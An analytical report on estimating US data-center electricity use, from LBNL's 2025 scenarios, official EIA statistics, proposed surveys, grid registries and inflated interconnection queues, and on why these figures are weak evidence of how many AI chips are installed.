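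The team also compared its new estimates with those in the 2016 report, which had projected flat consumption to 2020 because the team did not foresee the growth of AI. It even lowered its estimate for 2014, from about 70 TWh to about 60. Shipment data had changed by a few percent, the average PUE was lower, and the team now thought that more servers were in small data centers, where they are used less heavily. It had also overestimated the power of the largest servers by extrapolating growth of 7% a year over 13 years, which gave 20 kW per server in 2020, twice what the team now assumes.

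### The 2025 Update

Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, 4.7% of the national total. They say consumption grew by 14% from 2023, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023, less than the 176 TWh in the previous edition. Between editions, IDC lowered its figures for GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024, and the LBNL team lowered its estimate of how much power inference servers use, but neither change was based on new meter data.

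The main projection, the Reference Case, is 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8% of the country's expected electricity use. Each of the other scenarios changes one assumption or a closely related pair, except those in the last two rows of the table, which combine all the low or all the high values.

| Scenario | Change from the Reference Case | Electricity in 2030 | Difference |
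|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | – | 649 TWh | – |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| High Inference Energy | Inference servers are busier and draw more when idle | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| All low values | Combined, with slightly lower training utilization | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
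| All high values | Combined, with longer life and higher training utilization | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

The range of 521 to 843 TWh comes from a stress test and is not a confidence interval. Smith and colleagues think it unlikely that every assumption would be wrong in the same direction. But the range leaves out some possible errors. The Update holds PUE and the power of busy AI servers fixed, while the 2024 report varied both. It also excludes large changes in supply chains, regulation or the availability of grid power.

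In the scenarios, the electricity total depends only weakly on some chip counts. Adding 15% to shipments of ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, which are custom chips such as Google's TPUs) raises national consumption in 2030 by only 15 TWh, while the High Inference Energy assumptions raise it by 133 TWh. A moderate error in the number of custom chips would therefore be very hard to detect in a national electricity figure, even a perfectly measured one.

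### What the Update reveals about chips

The most useful numbers for estimating installed compute are the model's inputs. Just over 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024. About 5.1 million (73%) were GPUs, mostly Nvidia's H100 and H200, and about 1.9 million (27%) were ASICs, mostly TPUs and Meta's in-house chips in nearly equal numbers.

Smith and colleagues estimate that 30.9 million servers were installed at the end of 2024, including 4.2 million with accelerators. A "server" is a single computer within a rack, so one GB200 NVL72 rack counts as 18 servers with 4 GPUs each. Other GPU servers have 2 or 8. The 4.2 million servers could therefore contain about 8 million to 34 million accelerators. New servers in 2024 averaged between four and five accelerators, which would imply a total of just under 20 million, but the average may have been different in earlier years. Many of these accelerators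 would be older or smaller models, each equivalent to only a fraction of an H100.

The ASIC count is probably too high for the United States because it includes the whole world supply. Some of these chips are certainly abroad, since Google rents out TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan. If 15% of the 1.9 million ASICs shipped in 2024 went overseas, the American total for that year would fall by about 280,000. The Consolidated Deployment scenario allows for this, but only in the forecast years.

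The assumed five-year life is also uncertain. In the 2024 report, AI servers had the same life as ordinary ones, which reached 5.7 years by 2023. Smith and colleagues shortened it to match what IDC and Omdia report. They cite an unnamed Google architect who expected data-center GPUs to last one to three years, and a statement by Google that its eight-year-old TPUs were still fully used. Both could be true of particular machines even if the average for the whole stock is close to five years. Cutting the assumed life to four years reduces the projected number of AI servers in place in 2030 from nearly 19 million to 16 million.

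The forecasts of future chips need the most care because their units for high-end GPUs are not literal chips. Annual shipments rise to 19 million accelerators in 2030, but IDC told the LBNL team that it essentially forecasts high-end GPUs as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of the dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip). A future GPU with twice as much silicon would count as about two units. IDC can forecast the total amount of silicon without knowing how Nvidia will divide it among future products, because die supply currently limits production.

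This unit is sensible for forecasting electricity because power rises roughly with die size, but it is poor for measuring compute because newer chips generally perform more operations with the same amount of silicon. Multiplying the 2030 forecast by the speed of a B300 would therefore probably underestimate the computing capacity of those GPUs.

### How the chip forecasts changed

LBNL has bought several editions of IDC's chip data, and the forecasts have risen and fallen considerably between editions. The 2024 forecast had significantly more GPUs than the 2023 one, and LBNL used the two as the upper and lower bounds of its 2024 projections. According to Smith and colleagues, forecasts of GPU and ASIC shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half in recent editions. However, the revenue forecasts rose substantially between the middle and the end of 2025.

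Analysts partly derive the number of chips from revenue, which explains how one could rise while the other falls. They estimate total sales and divide by a modeled average price, then check the results against information from server makers, chip factories and memory suppliers. In a hypothetical example, they expect sales of $100 billion at $25,000 per chip, or 4 million chips. A year later they expect $120 billion at $50,000 per chip, or 2.4 million chips. Revenue has risen by 20% and the number of chips has fallen by 40%, but total compute has still grown if each chip is more than 1.7 times as fast. The switch to B300-equivalents accounts for some of the actual revision, though Smith and colleagues say that frequent changes and uncertainties remain.

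They made other changes to the model at the same time.

| | 2024 report | 2025 Update |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators covered | GPUs only | GPUs and ASICs |
| Life of AI servers | 5.7 years from 2023 | 5 years |
| Inference utilization | 40% | Rising to 20% by 2030 |
| Training's share of AI-server electricity | 50–53% in 2028 | About 20% in 2030 |
| Effect of shipping fewer accelerators | More ordinary servers take their place | Fewer servers in total |

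The number, type and use of chips all changed, but the electricity forecast for 2028 hardly did. The new figure of 464 TWh is close to the middle of the old range of 325 to 580 TWh. Two different fleets of AI hardware produced about the same national total, so an analyst could not determine from the total which fleet was the real one.

### Why the totals can't check the chip count

Running the model backwards shows the circularity. In the Reference Case for 2030, AI servers use 55% of 649 TWh, or 357 TWh, which is an average of about 41 GW. The main types of AI server average about 2.1 kW each in that year, so 41 GW implies about 19 million servers, which matches the Update's installed base.

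The match is not evidence that 19 million is right, because Smith and colleagues calculated the 357 TWh by multiplying their number of servers by their power per server, and the division reverses that calculation. If IDC's shipments were a quarter too high, the estimated electricity use of AI servers would also be a quarter too high, and the division would give the same wrong number of servers.

An analyst who uses different assumptions will get a different answer, but it will be no more independent:

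Estimated chips = LBNL's chips × (LBNL's power per chip × LBNL's PUE) ÷ (analyst's power per chip × analyst's PUE)

The only new inputs in this equation are the analyst's assumptions about power and PUE. A result 10% above IDC's count would mean that the analyst assumed less power per chip, not that IDC had missed chips.

A separate estimate of chip sales can test IDC's shipment figures, but comparing it with LBNL's total, which is based on shipment figures, would only compare two sales estimates indirectly. LBNL's figure of 4.7% for data centers' share of American electricity use is also a model estimate, though it is easy to misread as a measurement. The national total comes from official statistics, but the model supplies the data-center portion.

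Congress wanted to know how much electricity data centers use, and sales data are a reasonable starting point for LBNL's estimate when hardly anyone will share meter readings. Analysts err when they treat that estimate as new evidence about chips, because it already depends on those sales data.

### The same equipment can use a fifth more electricity

A measured national total would remove the circularity, but it would not be enough to determine the number of chips, because the same servers can use different amounts of electricity. The High Inference Energy scenario has exactly the same servers as the Reference Case but uses a fifth more electricity in 2030.

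Suppose this scenario is correct and utilities report a metered total of 782 TWh in 2030. AI servers would be using 59% of it, an average of about 53 GW. An analyst who knew that share but still assumed 2.1 kW per server would count about 25 million AI servers, roughly 6 million too many. The metered total would be accurate, so the whole error would come from the assumptions about how companies run their machines.

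Grid connection data would not show the difference either. The Reference Case would need about 148 GW of interconnection capacity, given LBNL's rough assumption that data centers use, on average, half the capacity they request. Smith and colleagues note that the High Inference Energy scenario would need the same capacity because the equipment is the same. Average use of that capacity would rise from 50% to about 60%, which is well within the uncertainty about current practice.

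Better data on inference servers would therefore improve chip estimates more than a more precise national total would. This scenario's two assumptions, idle power and inference utilization, are also among the weakest in the model, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### What the reports still add

The reports publish summaries of data that are otherwise expensive or confidential. An outsider would normally have to pay IDC or Omdia to learn how many accelerators shipped and how many were GPUs or ASICs. LBNL also explains how it turned these figures into an installed base, so readers can substitute their own assumptions where they doubt LBNL's. About 50 organizations reviewed the 2024 report, and the team held a workshop with industry engineers in October 2025 for the Update. This scrutiny of the assumptions was useful, but it could not replace missing measurements.

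The breakdown by equipment also helps to interpret a meter reading. LBNL's figures for 2023 include more than 40 TWh for GPU servers out of 176 TWh for all data centers. In 2024, according to Smith and colleagues, cooling and other infrastructure took 31% of the total and networking took 4.5%. Even with a share of cooling and networking added to the GPU servers' use, most of the electricity in 2023 had nothing to do with accelerators. Dividing the whole total by the power of an AI server would therefore have overestimated the number of chips several times over.

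The reports' prediction that data centers nationwide would use 192 TWh in 2024 could also be tested if the Energy Information Administration or a group of utilities measured that consumption. A large gap would show that LBNL's figure for stock, power or PUE was wrong, but not which one. A close match would make the combination of figures more believable, although two errors could still cancel out.

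### Other estimates and where their data come from

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has an estimate for American data centers close to LBNL's, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its April 2025 report, projects that American data centers will use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%. This implies about 185 TWh in 2024, within 4% of LBNL's 192. According to the IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), the agency relies on IDC for both the stock of equipment and data on how it operates. IDC is also the main data supplier for LBNL's model, so the two models should give similar results for recent years.

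Their forecasts differ much more. The IEA's figures imply about 425 TWh in 2030, a third below the Reference Case. Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to assumptions about shipments. The IEA presentation cites IDC data from 2024, while LBNL had data through November 2025. Such a large gap between models that use the same data supplier suggests that shipment forecasts go out of date quickly. In its 2026 follow-up, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA said that bottlenecks had made its more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. LBNL's scenarios don't model such bottlenecks.

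The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, is a partial exception. Smith and colleagues report that EPRI's 2026 scenarios range from roughly 390 to 800 TWh in 2030. Their own figure of 649 TWh falls well within that range. LBNL's 2024 report cited EPRI's previous study as an example of forecasts that extrapolate from utilities' own load forecasts. To the extent that EPRI still uses this approach, its errors should differ from LBNL's, but they include counting the duplicate and speculative projects in the utilities' forecasts. EPRI's new scenarios may not be fully independent of LBNL's work, since EPRI's brief on them links to LBNL's 2024 report. EPRI does offer more geographic detail. For example, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues estimate in *Powering Intelligence* that data centers will use 39–57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030.

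Company reports provide a better check on the totals. For *Data Centre Energy Use*, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) reviewed over 100 studies and separately collected the electricity use published by 60 of the largest data-center operators. From the company data, they estimated that data centers worldwide used 300–380 TWh in 2023, consistent with the best studies' average of 335 TWh. Companies can take their figures from meters and bills, so this agreement is much stronger evidence than the agreement between LBNL and the IEA. Kamiya and Coroamă still had to estimate part of the total, because the 60 operators covered only about three-quarters of the market for large commercial data centers and some reported electricity for the whole company. For the United States, they give a range of 120–195 TWh in 2023, which includes both of LBNL's figures for that year.

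The agreement does not extend to AI. The studies that Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed put AI's electricity use at only 10–50 TWh worldwide, while LBNL's 2024 report estimated more than 40 TWh for GPU servers in the United States alone. The company data can't resolve the difference because company totals don't show how much electricity went to accelerators.

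## Official electricity statistics and mandatory reporting

The United States has good official statistics on how much electricity utilities sell, but none that measure how much data centers use. In November 2026 EIA proposed a yearly survey to fill this gap, and a law signed in December may also change what utilities have to report. Until these produce data, researchers must infer data-center load from sales figures or estimate it site by site.

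### Sales by state and customer class

The main official source is Form EIA-861, which utilities fill in every year. They report their electricity sales, revenue and customer numbers in each state, split into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation classes. These figures come from the utilities' own meters and bills, so the state totals are much more reliable than modeled estimates.

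Official electricity statistics have no separate class for data centers and count most of them as commercial customers, along with offices, shops, hospitals and schools. But some utilities sort customers by size or by the rate they pay rather than by type of business, so a very large data center can be classed as industrial, along with steel mills. If a utility changes how it sorts customers, reported commercial sales can jump even though no customer is using more power. Adding the two classes together avoids this error but includes more unrelated load.

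### Inferring data-center load from growth in sales

Electricity sales in many states were nearly flat for years before data centers began to grow quickly, so an unusual rise stands out. The usual inference has the form

Data-center growth = actual sales − the sales expected without new data centers

The result depends on the last term, which nobody can observe. In a hypothetical state, commercial and industrial sales rose from 40 to 45 TWh in five years. If other customers' use would have stayed flat, new data centers account for 5 TWh. If it would have grown by 1% a year, they account for 3 TWh, and if it would have shrunk by 0.5% a year, 6 TWh. All three assumptions are reasonable, yet the highest estimate is twice the lowest. An estimate of the number of accelerators based on these figures would have at least the same spread.

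Hot summers and cold winters can also raise electricity sales temporarily, while electric heating and electric vehicles can raise them permanently. New factories are harder to separate from data centers because they are also large and geographically clustered. *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) reports that EIA expects national electricity use to rise by 2% in both 2026 and 2027 and attributes the growth to manufacturing as well as data centers.

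Cryptocurrency mining is the most awkward case because mines, like data centers, are buildings full of computers that run day and night, but their chips are mostly useless for AI. EIA preliminarily estimated that mining accounts for 0.6% to 2.3% of American electricity use, according to Utility Dive. At 2024 consumption levels, that would be roughly 25 to 94 TWh, and the top of the range is about half of LBNL's modeled total for all data centers.

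The form allows some checks on whether a data center caused the growth. A data center adds a great deal of consumption but only one customer, so average sales per customer should rise. If the growth came from hundreds of new shops and offices, the number of customers would rise too. The analyst can also check whether the growth is concentrated in the one utility that serves a known campus. Monthly sales, which EIA collects from a sample of utilities, can help rule out air conditioning because data centers add load all year. None of these checks reliably distinguishes a data center from a mine or a factory that runs around the clock, so the analyst also needs a list of local sites.

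Oregon is a favorable case for this method because data centers account for most of its growth in electricity use. *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026), a Grist article published by Fortune, describes an analysis for the state by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia. They estimated that data centers' share of Oregon's electricity use rose from about 3% in 2015 to about 23% in 2025. Data centers also accounted for approximately 96% of the growth in sales between 2020 and 2025, so attributing all of that growth to them would have been nearly right.

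The 96% is a share of net growth, so increases and decreases in other customers' use could have largely offset each other. For example, homes could have used more electricity while paper mills used less. In a state where other customers' use fell overall, data centers would account for more than 100% of the growth.

Shares also understate how fast data-center load grew. If all other electricity use in Oregon had stayed constant, a rise in the data-center share from 3% to 23% would mean that data-center consumption grew nearly tenfold and total sales by about a quarter. But much of that increase would have been ordinary cloud computing, especially in the earlier years, and the sales data don't separate it from AI computing.

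### The Harvard-led study of 403 sites

Fortune reports that a study led by Harvard researchers, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, collected the locations and building footprints of as many American hyperscale data centers as the team could verify. Hyperscale data centers are very large sites, typically run by or for the biggest cloud companies. The team found 403 and converted their power capacity into a theoretical electricity use of about 82 TWh a year, or roughly 2% of national consumption.

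That is an average of 9.4 GW, or 23 MW per site. Like LBNL's figure, it is modeled, but the team built it from individual sites rather than equipment sales, so the two should have mostly different errors. LBNL's 192 TWh for 2024 has a broader scope, covering data centers of every size, so the gap does not show that either figure is wrong.

An energy estimate based on capacity depends heavily on the assumed capacity utilization. Assuming 80%, the top of Epoch AI's range, instead of LBNL's rough figure of 50% would raise the estimate for the same buildings by 60%.

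The researchers divided their own estimate for each state by the electricity that utilities reported selling there in 2024, so EIA's sales data provide only the denominator of the state figures.

| State | Estimated use by the hyperscale sites, as a share of state sales |
|---|---|
| Oregon | 18.6% |
| Virginia | 15.5% |
| Iowa | 13.1% |

Oregon's 18.6% is below the 23% that ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia found. Part of the gap should come from smaller data centers, which the Harvard team left out, and part from another year of growth. Errors in assumed utilization could account for the rest, or could be making the gap look smaller than it is.

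Virginia offers a better test because the state's largest utility has published its own figure. Dominion Energy estimated that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The Harvard team's estimate for its 142 Virginia sites equals only about 15% of the electricity sold in the state. The two percentages have different denominators, since Dominion does not serve the whole state. But if Dominion supplied, say, three-quarters of Virginia's electricity, the data centers it serves would alone account for 21% of the state total. The Harvard figure therefore probably undercounts Virginia's data centers as a whole, as Fortune also concludes.

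Estimating the number of accelerators also requires knowing how much of the 82 TWh goes to AI. Under the PUE, networking overhead and training assumptions used earlier, 82 TWh would be enough for about 9 million H100s if the 403 sites held nothing else, but fewer than 2 million if AI servers took a fifth of the IT power. The study's list of verified buildings may be more useful than its total, because an analyst can look up the permits and utility records for each building.

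### EIA's pilot surveys

EIA could avoid these inferences by asking the operators. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged it to do so every year and to make responses mandatory. Their letter cited a 1974 law that lets the agency require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

On the same day, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilots. It had identified 196 companies operating data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the area of Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA used web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in the Northern Virginia and DC area. It asked each company about at least one data center but not necessarily all of them, so the pilots could not produce a regional total even if every company answered.

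The pilot survey was meant to find out which questions operators can answer well. In its April reply to Warren, EIA (2026) listed the survey topics as annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, the type of data center, its floor area and year of construction, cooling, PUE and "server metrics". Each site received only some of the questions, to save the operators time. The agency planned to run a second round in at least three more states, finish both rounds by the end of September, and then conduct a mandatory national survey.

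"Server metrics" is the only item on the list that might relate directly to the number of chips. It could mean the number of servers, their rated power, how busy they are, or all of these. A count of servers would be of limited use without knowing their type, since one AI server can draw as much power as a dozen or more ordinary ones.

Nine of 50 data centers responded to EIA's earlier voluntary pilot, which shows why the agency wants a mandatory survey. At that rate, a voluntary survey of 196 companies would yield about 35 responses. Those companies may also differ from the rest, so scaling up their figures to the whole industry would be risky.

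### Form EIA-872

On November 27, 2026, EIA published a proposal for a national Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872), which would cover every data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. According to Voltgrid News' summary of the Federal Register notice, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and to spend a total of 12,200 hours on it, or about 8.7 hours each. EIA would start the survey in 2027 and collect data for the previous year.

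The one-megawatt threshold is low enough to include any AI cluster of much importance, since one megawatt of IT power supports only about 690 H100s. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that the definition covers separate buildings, clearly marked-off parts of buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. Including campuses matters because an owner could otherwise divide one large site into several that fall below the threshold.

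It is still unknown whether EIA will ask about accelerators. According to Voltgrid News, the notice does not itemize the questions and describes their subject as energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics," which could include accelerators. The notice also does not state whether companies would have to respond, although EIA's April letter described a mandatory survey. The public comment period closes on January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

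EIA has reason to be careful about asking companies for sensitive data. In February 2024 it began a survey of cryptocurrency miners under an emergency authorization that let it skip the usual public comment. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued, objecting to the lack of a full review and to questions about what it called proprietary data. Utility Dive reports that EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy any data it had collected. The comment period for Form EIA-872 removes the objection about review, but the one about proprietary data could easily return if EIA asked AI companies how many chips they have, which many of them treat as a trade secret.

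At colocation sites, a landlord rents out space and power to other companies. The landlord knows the site's electricity use and PUE but may not know what is inside the tenants' servers. A survey of facility operators would therefore collect good data on electricity but poor data on accelerators, unless EIA also surveyed the tenants.

EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. The law also allows the government to use individual answers only for statistical purposes, so officials could not use the form to check how much compute a particular company has. Confidentiality probably makes honest answers more likely, but it also prevents researchers from using the public figures to check estimates more detailed than national or perhaps regional ones, such as those for individual sites.

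Annual consumption also lags behind the number of chips in place. If a fleet's power draw rises steadily from 100 to 200 MW over a year, it averages 150 MW, so an estimate based on annual energy use would be a quarter too low at year-end. By the time EIA released the figure, the fleet would probably have grown again. The simplest remedy would be to ask for installed IT capacity on the last day of the year as well as annual energy use.

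### Changes to Form EIA-861

Congress has taken a second approach, through the utilities. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The law is mainly meant to speed up infrastructure permits. While the bill was before the Senate, Fortune reported that it would direct EIA to measure data-center electricity use explicitly. 商傳媒 reports that the law requires EIA to revise Form EIA-861 to cover sites with computing loads.

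If EIA carries this out as described, utilities would report sales to data centers separately instead of including them in the commercial and industrial classes. The figures would come from billing records, and utilities already fill in the form, so nonresponse should be a much smaller problem than in a survey of operators. Because EIA publishes Form EIA-861 data by utility, a separate line for a small utility with one big data center would come close to publishing that site's annual consumption, unless EIA withheld it.

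If the definition of a computing load includes cryptocurrency mines, the new series will combine mining equipment with data center equipment, which AI researchers need to count separately. Utilities may struggle to recognize smaller data centers, particularly those that share an office building's meter with other tenants. They also cannot report what computers their customers use, so the revised form would not cover PUE, server utilization or accelerators.

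EIA could check the two forms against each other by comparing the operators' total with the utilities' total for the same year. The operators' figures should be higher than the utilities' wherever data centers generate power on site, and EIA asked about such generation in its pilots. A large gap that on-site generation could not explain would suggest that one of the lists of data centers was incomplete.

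### Registries of large loads

Grid operators want to know about individual sites because they must balance supply and demand. In July 2026, PJM proposed a registry of large users. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, reports that under the plan, large users in 13 states could have their power cut back during shortages. According to 商傳媒, FERC has since approved a proposal requiring utilities, including those in PJM's territory, to report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry of large loads.

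Under the earlier assumptions, a 50 MW site can hold nearly 29,000 H100s. The threshold would therefore capture the largest AI campuses but miss many of the smaller sites that Form EIA-872 would cover. A company that spread its chips across several 40 MW buildings with separate connections might not appear, depending on how PJM treats related sites.

A registry would help count chips mainly by linking a name and a location to a megawatt figure that utilities keep up to date. The Department of Energy has pressed for something similar. Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, describes an October filing in which the department told FERC that it would be useful to continuously track whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled. The department wanted to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for it,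 but the same records would let an analyst replace a project's requested 500 MW with the amount that had been built.

Outside researchers would benefit only if PJM published or shared the entries. It may not, since grid operators often treat information about individual customers as confidential. A government with access to the registry could still use it to choose which sites to examine more closely.

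### Ireland and the European Union

Ireland already has the kind of statistic that a revised Form EIA-861 could provide. Its Central Statistics Office identifies data center meters and adds up their readings, using data from the company that runs the distribution network. Data centers used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015, 21% in 2023 and 22% in 2024. They used just under 7 TWh in 2024, an average of about 800 MW.

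The office's figures are measurements, so they don't depend on estimating what sales would have been without data centers or on persuading operators to answer a questionnaire. The remaining errors come from data centers that the office has not identified and from power that sites generate themselves. The figures track growth in the load precisely, but they don't show how much of it is AI because the office publishes only electricity consumption.

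Under rules adopted in 2024, the European Union requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. The reports include the installed IT power, the site's total energy use and the energy used by IT equipment. An analyst can calculate PUE from the last two figures instead of assuming a value.

The European operators also report a measure of server capacity, but it does not count accelerators by model, and an analyst could not convert it into H100-equivalents without knowing how operators had treated their AI servers. The European Commission publishes only aggregates for countries and for the whole Union, so outsiders cannot match the reported figures to particular sites. Many eligible data centers also did not report in the first round, whereas the Irish method does not depend on data centers' cooperation.

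### Which questions would help to count chips

The table compares the information in the three systems. The American column covers EIA's 2026 pilots because the final questions for Form EIA-872 are not public.

| Information | EIA pilots | European Union | Ireland | What it would replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the grid | Modeled national totals |
| On-site generation | Yes | Partly | No | Guesses about power that utilities don't meter |
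| PUE, or IT energy | Yes | Yes | No | An assumed PUE |
| Installed IT power | Not listed | Yes | No | An assumed design capacity |
| Servers | "Server metrics" | Server capacity | No | Possibly an assumed AI share or utilization |
| Accelerators by model | Not listed | No | No | Nearly every step of the conversion |

Most of these fields, such as PUE, would improve the parts of the calculation that are already fairly reliable. None of the three systems clearly collects the share of IT power that goes to AI, which matters much more at a cloud company's campus.

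If companies refused to disclose chip counts, EIA could ask for the total rated power of their servers that contain accelerators, as of the end of the year. Owners can add this up from their equipment records. The estimate would then not require PUE, the AI share or server utilization, and it would include idle chips. It would still depend heavily on the type of chip, because one megawatt of rated server power corresponds to about 780 H100s or about 545 GB200 chips, and the latter are equivalent to roughly 1,380 H100s. Asking for the year the servers were installed would reduce this uncertainty without requiring companies to name their chips.

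## Requests for power: speculative and duplicate projects

Until official surveys measure data-center consumption, the industry's largest public numbers come from utilities' lists of requests for power. Many of the projects on these lists will never be built at the place or size requested. Some are duplicates, where one real plan appears on several lists. Others are speculative, because the developer has no customer, financing or site. When a developer withdraws a duplicate, the data center may still open somewhere else, but a speculative project that fails adds no chips anywhere.

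### Why developers request more than they build

Developers rarely know which site will get power and permits first, so it makes sense for them to apply in several places. Karl Rábago, a former Texas utility commissioner, told Utility Dive that developers will keep buying queue positions as long as each one costs less than its expected value. Suppose an application costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of being the fastest route to power and saving $20 million. Its expected value is $1 million, ten times its cost, so it makes sense to apply, and probably to apply to the next utility too.

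Companies with plenty of customers also request power for surplus projects. Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who runs the grid software company Camus Energy, told Utility Dive that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google propose several times as many projects as they are likely to need. She said less experienced developers abandon an even higher proportion.

St. John reports in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem* that some developers with land and grid access speculate by filing requests without a firm partner. An approved connection can make the land much more valuable to a company that has customers. Levy (2025) reports in *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don't exist yet* that Igal Feibush, who heads a Pennsylvania data-center developer, expects the vast majority of proposals to fall through because many of their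 backers are new to the business.

### Why utilities can't see the overlap

Developers hide their early plans from competitors and potential local opponents by buying land through companies with vague names and using non-disclosure agreements. According to Levy, PJM has found that developers often won't tell a utility whether they have applied elsewhere.

Utilities treat customer information as confidential and rarely share it with one another. Wilson and Meyer (2025) reviewed forecasting practices in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit for grid engineers. They found that privacy rules can even limit what customer information a utility's own forecasting team may use. Zachary Ruzycki, planning director at Great River Energy in Minnesota, told Utility Dive that some of the requests it had received could be duplicates but that there was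 no good way to tell which.

MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, can detect some duplicate requests. If a customer files the same blueprints for several locations, MISO infers that they are alternatives and lowers its estimate of the odds that each will be built. But Wilson and Meyer note that developers often apply before finishing their engineering plans, so this method will probably miss many early duplicates.

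### How large the queues are

Oncor, the largest electricity delivery company in Texas, counted roughly 186 GW of data-center requests in June 2025. At the time, ERCOT's queue for the whole region held only 156 GW due by 2030, according to White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025). The queue was probably smaller because Oncor had not yet passed many of its requests on to ERCOT.

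That delay also affects the apparent growth of ERCOT's queue. The queue rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025 (Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*). By early April 2026, many submissions from Oncor had raised it above 410 GW (RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026)). Some of the increase since November may therefore reflect when Oncor submitted its requests rather than when developers made them.

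| Date | ERCOT load queue |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW |
| June 2025 | 156 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| Early April 2026 | over 410 GW |
| June 2026 | 438 GW |
| August 2026 | 474 GW (estimate) |

The June 2026 figure comes from Walton (2026), in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, who reports that data centers made up almost 90% of the queue. The August figure is more than five times the 86 GW peak demand that ERCOT forecast for 2025. According to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026), the forecasts that result from these requests imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production within six years, but ERCOT says they are wrong because of the influx of data centers.

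Georgia Power's list is smaller, but a larger share of it is uncommitted. *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, from the energy research nonprofit RMI, reports that as of May 2026 the utility's pipeline could add up to 68 GW of demand by 2032, about four times the utility's historic peak. More than 60 GW of this was still in early technical review, with no binding commitment.

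Adding up such lists would not give a national total, because a project on both the Texas and Georgia lists would count twice.

### PJM's large-load adjustments

PJM's forecast includes "large-load adjustments", which are amounts that member utilities ask it to add for big new customers. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's residential utility customers, added up the requests for the 2026 forecast in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025).

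| Year | Adjustments in the 2025 forecast | Utilities' requests for the 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 19 GW | 32 GW |
| 2030 | 33 GW | 60 GW |
| 2032 | 49 GW | 81 GW |

The right-hand column shows what utilities requested before PJM's review, not the figures PJM adopted. The utilities also reported a higher set of figures for the "capacity" that customers wanted, which came to 86 GW in 2030.

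The Maryland office objected that utilities used very different standards to decide which projects to include, and that they had an incentive to include too many because they earn a return on new transmission lines. It also argued that the totals were implausible. A Department of Energy study had projected about 15 GW of data-center growth in PJM's territory by 2030, a quarter of what the utilities requested. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, 32 GW of new data centers by 2028 would cost about $1 trillion. The four largest cloud companies and OpenAI were on track to spend $325 billion on data centers nationwide in 2025.

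Spending is a useful check because a company can file the same project five times but will only pay to build it once. However, the comparison sets one year's spending against several years of construction. Three years of spending at the 2025 rate would come to nearly $1 trillion, and building everything requested would require almost all of that to go to PJM's territory. That is still implausible, but less so than the one-year comparison suggests, and companies have since raised their spending plans. The office also pointed out that PJM covers only about a fifth of the American population, but this is weaker evidence because data centers cluster in places like Northern Virginia for reasons that have little to do with population.

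PJM tightened its rules for the 2026 forecast. RMI reports that projects due within three years must show firm commitments, such as a service or construction agreement. PJM discounts later projects unless they have reached milestones such as control of a site.

### How much of the total is inflation?

The most quoted multiples are expert opinions. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied computing and energy for decades, told St. John that developers "maybe" approach "five or more utilities" for a single data center. Atkinson estimates that utilities receive five to ten times more requests than there are data centers being built. Neither figure comes with data. Koomey was describing duplicates, while Atkinson's ratio also includes speculative projects and ordinary cancellations. Joe Bowring, who leads PJM's independent market monitor, told Levy that "nobody really knows."

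Wilson and Meyer report that 55% of the large load due to be in service in ERCOT in 2024 was in service by February 2025. That share probably overstates how many of today's requests will succeed, because those projects were already close to completion and most of the current queue arrived later. But it may understate how many of the 2024 projects will eventually open. RMI reports that large loads due in 2022–2024 were about 220 days late on average, so some of the missing 45% may only have been delayed.

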